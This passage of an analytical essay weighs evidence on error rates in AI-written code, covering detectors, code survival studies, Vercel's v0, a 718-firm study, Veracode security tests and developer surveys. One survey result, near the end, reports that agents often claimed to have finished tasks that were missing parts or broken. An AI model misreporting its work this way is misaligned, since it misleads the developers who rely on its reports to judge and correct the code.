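All five cover only what somebody has noticed or changed, so none of them measures the residual error rate. Defect density also depends on how verbose the code is. Suppose a 2,000-line program has ten known defects, or five per thousand lines. If a model wrote the same program in 4,000 lines with the same ten defects, the density would halve, but users would run into as many faults. This is a concern with agents because Orlanski and colleagues found far more wasteful and duplicated lines in agent-written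 code than in human projects.

Waiting for defects to appear takes time, so many researchers count warnings from static analysers instead. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports 429,247 such warnings in human-written Python, more than in code by ChatGPT or DeepSeek but fewer than in code by Qwen. Almost half of the warnings in the human-written code (202,259) came from one rule, which forbids using a name that another part of the program marks as internal. Code that breaks this rule often works correctly. Such a ranking can therefore depend on one analyser setting.

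### More code at the same defect rate

The number of defects that users meet depends on the defect rate and on the amount of code. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a month with 2.5 defects per thousand lines, and reviewers catch 60% of the defects in the code they read. The team then releases 100 defects a month. If AI triples the output at the same quality and reviewers keep up, it releases 300. But if the reviewers only have time for 100,000 lines, released defects grow much faster than output:

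| Lines written per month | Defects in the drafts | Defects that reviewers catch | Defects released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 200,000 | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| 300,000 | 750 | 150 | 600 |

Some companies report much larger increases in output. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Defect density would have to fall by the same factor to keep the number of new defects per engineer constant. These figures don't measure how well the code worked.

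### Which code did a model write?

A repository records who saved a change, which may not be who wrote it. Some agents open pull requests (proposed sets of changes) under their own names or add a line to the commit that credits them as co-author. When a developer copies a function from a chat window, the repository has no such record of the model's involvement.

Software that tries to recognise AI-written code misses much of it. *From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a leading commercial detector found only 15% to 64% of AI-written code, depending on the model and on whether it was judging functions or whole classes. Missed code is counted as human, which makes AI and human code look more alike than they are. Suppose AI code has four defects per thousand lines, human code has two, and each makes up half of a project. If a detector finds only 40% of the AI code, the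 apparent human rate rises to 2.75, and AI code seems to have about 1.5 times as many defects per line instead of twice as many.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, used detectors of AI-generated code to estimate how many bugs come from models. Among bugs that people had already labelled, the detectors flagged the code as AI-generated for 10.79% of those from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws, and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz.

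These shares can't be read as error rates without knowing how much of the code models wrote. If models wrote 5% of the code in those projects, 10.79% of the bugs would be about twice their share, but if they wrote 25%, it would be less than half. The researchers had no record of who or what wrote the code, so they describe all their results as indirect evidence.

They also found that the share of code that looked AI-generated in eight active repositories fell between 2021 and 2025, even though many developers took up AI tools in that period. This raises doubts about the detectors, which may be worse at recognising code from newer models. Rahman trained a separate detector that distinguished GPT-3.5's functions from human ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but its AUROC for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.71.

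Repositories also leave out mistakes that an agent corrects before committing its work. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined full session transcripts from a project that Claude wrote entirely. In 15 of 105 instances of code generation (14.3%), Claude introduced an error and fixed it before any commit. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the code. In the other three, Claude changed the code correctly but failed to update the tests. The two-state model describes this kind of repair, but a study of commits alone would count all 15 instances as successes. No comparable figure exists for human programmers because nobody records their discarded drafts.

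### Reverts and bug fixes

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. The researchers also looked at the commit that came just before each human bug fix in the same file. Each of the three agents they compared had made fewer of these commits than its share of all commits would predict. They take this as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

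The evidence is suggestive, but the last commit to a file may be unrelated to the bug, which could be years old or in a function the agent didn't edit. A low revert rate could also mean developers give agents safer work, or find it easier to ask an agent for a correction than to undo its change.

Another result from the same census seems to suggest the opposite. After projects adopted Claude Code, the share of commits that fixed bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. The rise could come from new bugs or from old ones that developers finally had time to fix with Claude's help, and a count of bug fixes can't distinguish between the two.

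### How long agent-written code survives

If code written by agents were disposable, developers would soon have to replace it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) therefore measures how long such code lasts, from when its pull request is merged until a later commit changes or deletes it. This measure is deliberately neutral about quality, because people also modify code to extend it.

Rahman's early results, from 156 open-source repositories, suggested that code from most agents lasts longer than human code. The hazard ratio compares how likely the code is to change at any given moment with how likely human code is to change, so a value below 1 means that it lasts longer:

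| Author of the code | Share modified | Median time to first modification | Hazard ratio, any change | Hazard ratio, structural changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code | 51.3% | 208 days | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI Codex | 51.2% | 206 days | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Devin | 68.7% | 155 days | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Humans | 71.0% | 101 days | 1 | 1 |

The last column excludes changes to names, values and formatting. By that measure, code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, lasted about as long as human code. Rahman also reported that 49.1% of the modifications to Devin's code were corrections, compared with 37.9% for human code, and concluded that autonomous agents produce hidden defects.

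That conclusion held up poorly in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 repositories and varied nine choices that such studies have to make. One choice is whether to treat lines as independent. A single commit that reorganises a file can change thousands of lines, so a million lines may provide far less evidence than a million independent ones would, as with repeated runs of one benchmark task.

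The result for Devin depended on whether the researchers treated lines of code as independent. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. Only three did once the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. When they compared Devin's code only with human code in the same repositories, no analysis found a difference. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more analyses than chance would explain.

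The finding about corrections depended on how software classified the commits. Keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix", often disagreed with human labels, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Language models reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people. Developers appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code only when the keyword rules classified the commits.

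The same problem affects an earlier study by Xia and Miller, which found that developers replace agents' code about as often as human code but correct it more often (hazard ratio 1.49). When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result for corrections depended on which classifier they used.

Survival is also weak evidence that code is correct. Developers might leave code alone because they don't understand it, although Rahman found some evidence against this, since files without a human co-owner changed more often than shared ones (61.3% compared with 56.7%). These studies also include only code that a project accepted, not the drafts that reviewers rejected. If people stopped reviewing, the code that entered these projects would probably be worse.

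Rahman and colleagues found that humans make most of the modifications to agents' code once it is in use, however one counts them. When an agent modifies such code, it is almost always the agent that wrote it.

A study listed by Kadam found that 22.7% of the issues introduced by AI-authored commits remained in the latest version of the project. But 89.3% of all the issues were "code smells", signs of poor structure that don't necessarily affect what the program does.

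Records of individual bugs can show what kinds of faults get through, but not the error rate. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) draws on 72 studies to classify such bugs. In a classification by Tambon and colleagues, which Rahman cites, the most common types were misread requests (23% to 24%) and missed edge cases (18% to 23%).

### Vercel's ten percent

Companies can see failures that public repositories don't record. In January 2026, the web hosting company Vercel published a post on how it had made v0, its AI website builder, more reliable. *Vercel — How we made v0 an effective coding agent* (2026), on sysdesign-wiki, summarises the post, and the wiki's *LLM code-generation error rate* quotes Vercel's estimate that generated code "can have errors as often as 10% of the time".

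For a page of 2,000 tokens, a 10% failure rate implies one fatal token in about 19,000 under the compounding formula. But Vercel gave the 10% figure from experience, without a count of generations, and "as often as" suggests an upper limit rather than an average.

According to sysdesign-wiki, the company measures success as the share of generations that produce a working website in the preview instead of an error or a blank screen. A website that loads but shows the wrong price counts as a success. The preview is therefore a simple check for crashes, but how often it passes websites with other errors is unknown.

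To raise the success rate, Vercel's software gives the model up-to-date information about the libraries it uses and a set of example files. It also finds and replaces faulty text while the model is still writing. Vercel reports a double-digit increase in the success rate from the whole system. Such an increase from a starting rate of 90% would leave almost no failures, so the two figures probably describe different sets of requests.

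### Code and output at 718 firms

The largest study of companies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

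They distinguished assistants, which suggest code as a person types, from agents, which carry out longer tasks:

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks completed and put into use | No significant change | No significant change |

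For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks. The researchers also estimated how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain.

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. This fits the example in which reviewers can't keep up, except that these firms seem to have delayed the code instead of releasing it unread. More revisions could mean that agents write worse code, or that engineers check their drafts less carefully before submitting them. The study doesn't count defects after release, so it can't show whether the extra review kept quality constant.

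Ars Technica covered the study in October 2026, and Slashdot relayed the story under the headline *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). That headline is slightly too strong, because the data are compatible with an increase in output of several percent. The records also end in March 2026, and agents have improved considerably since then. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research with a similar pattern and reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks.

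The Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences funded the study. Jellyfish supplied the data and checked the paper only for confidential information. This makes the study more independent than most of the industry figures that follow.

### Security tests with a 56% pass rate

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, tests whether models write secure code without being asked to. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 80 tasks in four programming languages. Each task is a function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. The function can be completed in at least two ways, one of which has a known security flaw. Veracode ran its own scanner on the functions the models completed.

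The 11 newest models chose the secure version 56% of the time on average. The best, GPT-5.5, chose it 68% of the time, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. The average has hardly changed from the 55% in Veracode's first report, even though nearly all of the code now compiles, including almost all of the insecure functions.

The average hides an enormous difference between the four types of flaw. These are the pass rates that Veracode gives for each:

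| Type of flaw | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption methods | 87% |
| SQL injection (input that alters a database query) | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (input that runs as code on a web page) | 15% |
| Log injection (input that forges entries in a log) | 12% |

A test with only the top two types would have a pass rate of about 85%, and one with only the bottom two about 14%. The overall figure therefore depends largely on Veracode's choice of tasks.

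Veracode attributes the gap to the fact that encryption and database queries have a standard safe form, which a model can use anywhere. To prevent the other two flaws, the model has to know whether a piece of text came from a user. A single function often doesn't contain that information, so missing context again limits what the model can get right. Veracode calls this a limitation of the models' architecture, but the test doesn't establish that, because it withheld the rest of the program. An agent with access to the whole project could look up where the text comes from.

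Veracode's test doesn't support the claim by Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, that AI "still ships a security hole in nearly half of" the code it writes. Veracode picked tasks in which a flaw was possible, but most functions in ordinary software can't contain any of the four flaws it tested for. It also tested models on their own, without the instructions, scanners and reviewers that a company might add. Veracode relied solely on its scanner to identify flaws and didn't review the results by hand, though it chose flaws that it believes the scanner detects accurately. The company has a commercial interest in results that show a need for scanning.

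Agents don't necessarily do better. Kadam lists a study that gave agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, but even the best agent wrote code that was both working and secure only 25.1% of the time. The tasks focus on places where security had already failed once, so they are harder than average.

### Surveys about outages and verification

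Surveys collect what people remember and believe. In one from the summer of 2026, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The 300 respondents work on complex, critical software at large companies in the US and UK. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo (InfoQ, 2026, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*). Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if managers worry about bugs.

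Nobody counted the incidents or checked their causes. Even if every answer is accurate, 81% is the share of organisations that had at least one incident, not the share of changes that failed. If one in 600 AI-written changes caused an incident, an organisation that released 1,000 of them in six months would have an 81% chance of at least one incident. Large companies release many more changes than that, so the figure is compatible with a very low failure rate per change. It also lacks a comparison with human-written code, which causes outages too.

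The leaders also estimated that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said that releases were no faster than before AI. The answer about releases is more credible than opinion alone because it agrees with the records that Chen and Stratton analysed.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often saw output that was plausible but incorrect. These percentages count developers who often notice a problem, so they don't measure the share of tasks that go wrong. Most respondents (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, and half of all respondents said this but also found at least five kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding.

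Data from code review tools have a similar weakness, though they look more objective. Kodus, which sells an AI reviewer, says in *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) that AI "writes 1.6× more bugs than humans". The figure compares review findings per pull request, not confirmed bugs, and covers 22,743 pull requests by AI. Larger pull requests would attract more findings even if the quality per line were the same. Developers acted on only about a third of the reviewer's suggestions, including 34.5% of those about bugs. Some of the rest may have been real bugs that developers ignored, but many were probably false alarms or too minor to fix.

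### Where people have stopped reading the code

Companies clearly use models to write much of their code, but there is less evidence that they have stopped reviewing it. Chen and Stratton found that firms with agents spend more time on review. Infobae reports that engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. A person may have read and approved the changes even when a model wrote the entire project, as in *Between the Commits*.

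The clearest case of full automation among these examples is the preview in v0, which can run a new website before anyone has read its code. Skipping review is reasonable here because a failed preview does little harm and the user can see at once that something is wrong. If the user publishes the website and customers start entering their payment details, a hidden error in the same code can do far more harm, and a preview that loads correctly is no evidence that the payments are secure.

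Critical software also seems to be losing some of its review less deliberately. The leaders in Undo's survey estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before their teams fully understand it. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study's conclusion that verification "has not kept pace" with the use of such code. Someone may still have approved these changes, but a reviewer who doesn't understand a change will catch fewer of its errors, so a company can keep paying for review and lose most of the benefit. METR's maintainers, who did read the patches, rejected many that had passed their tests.
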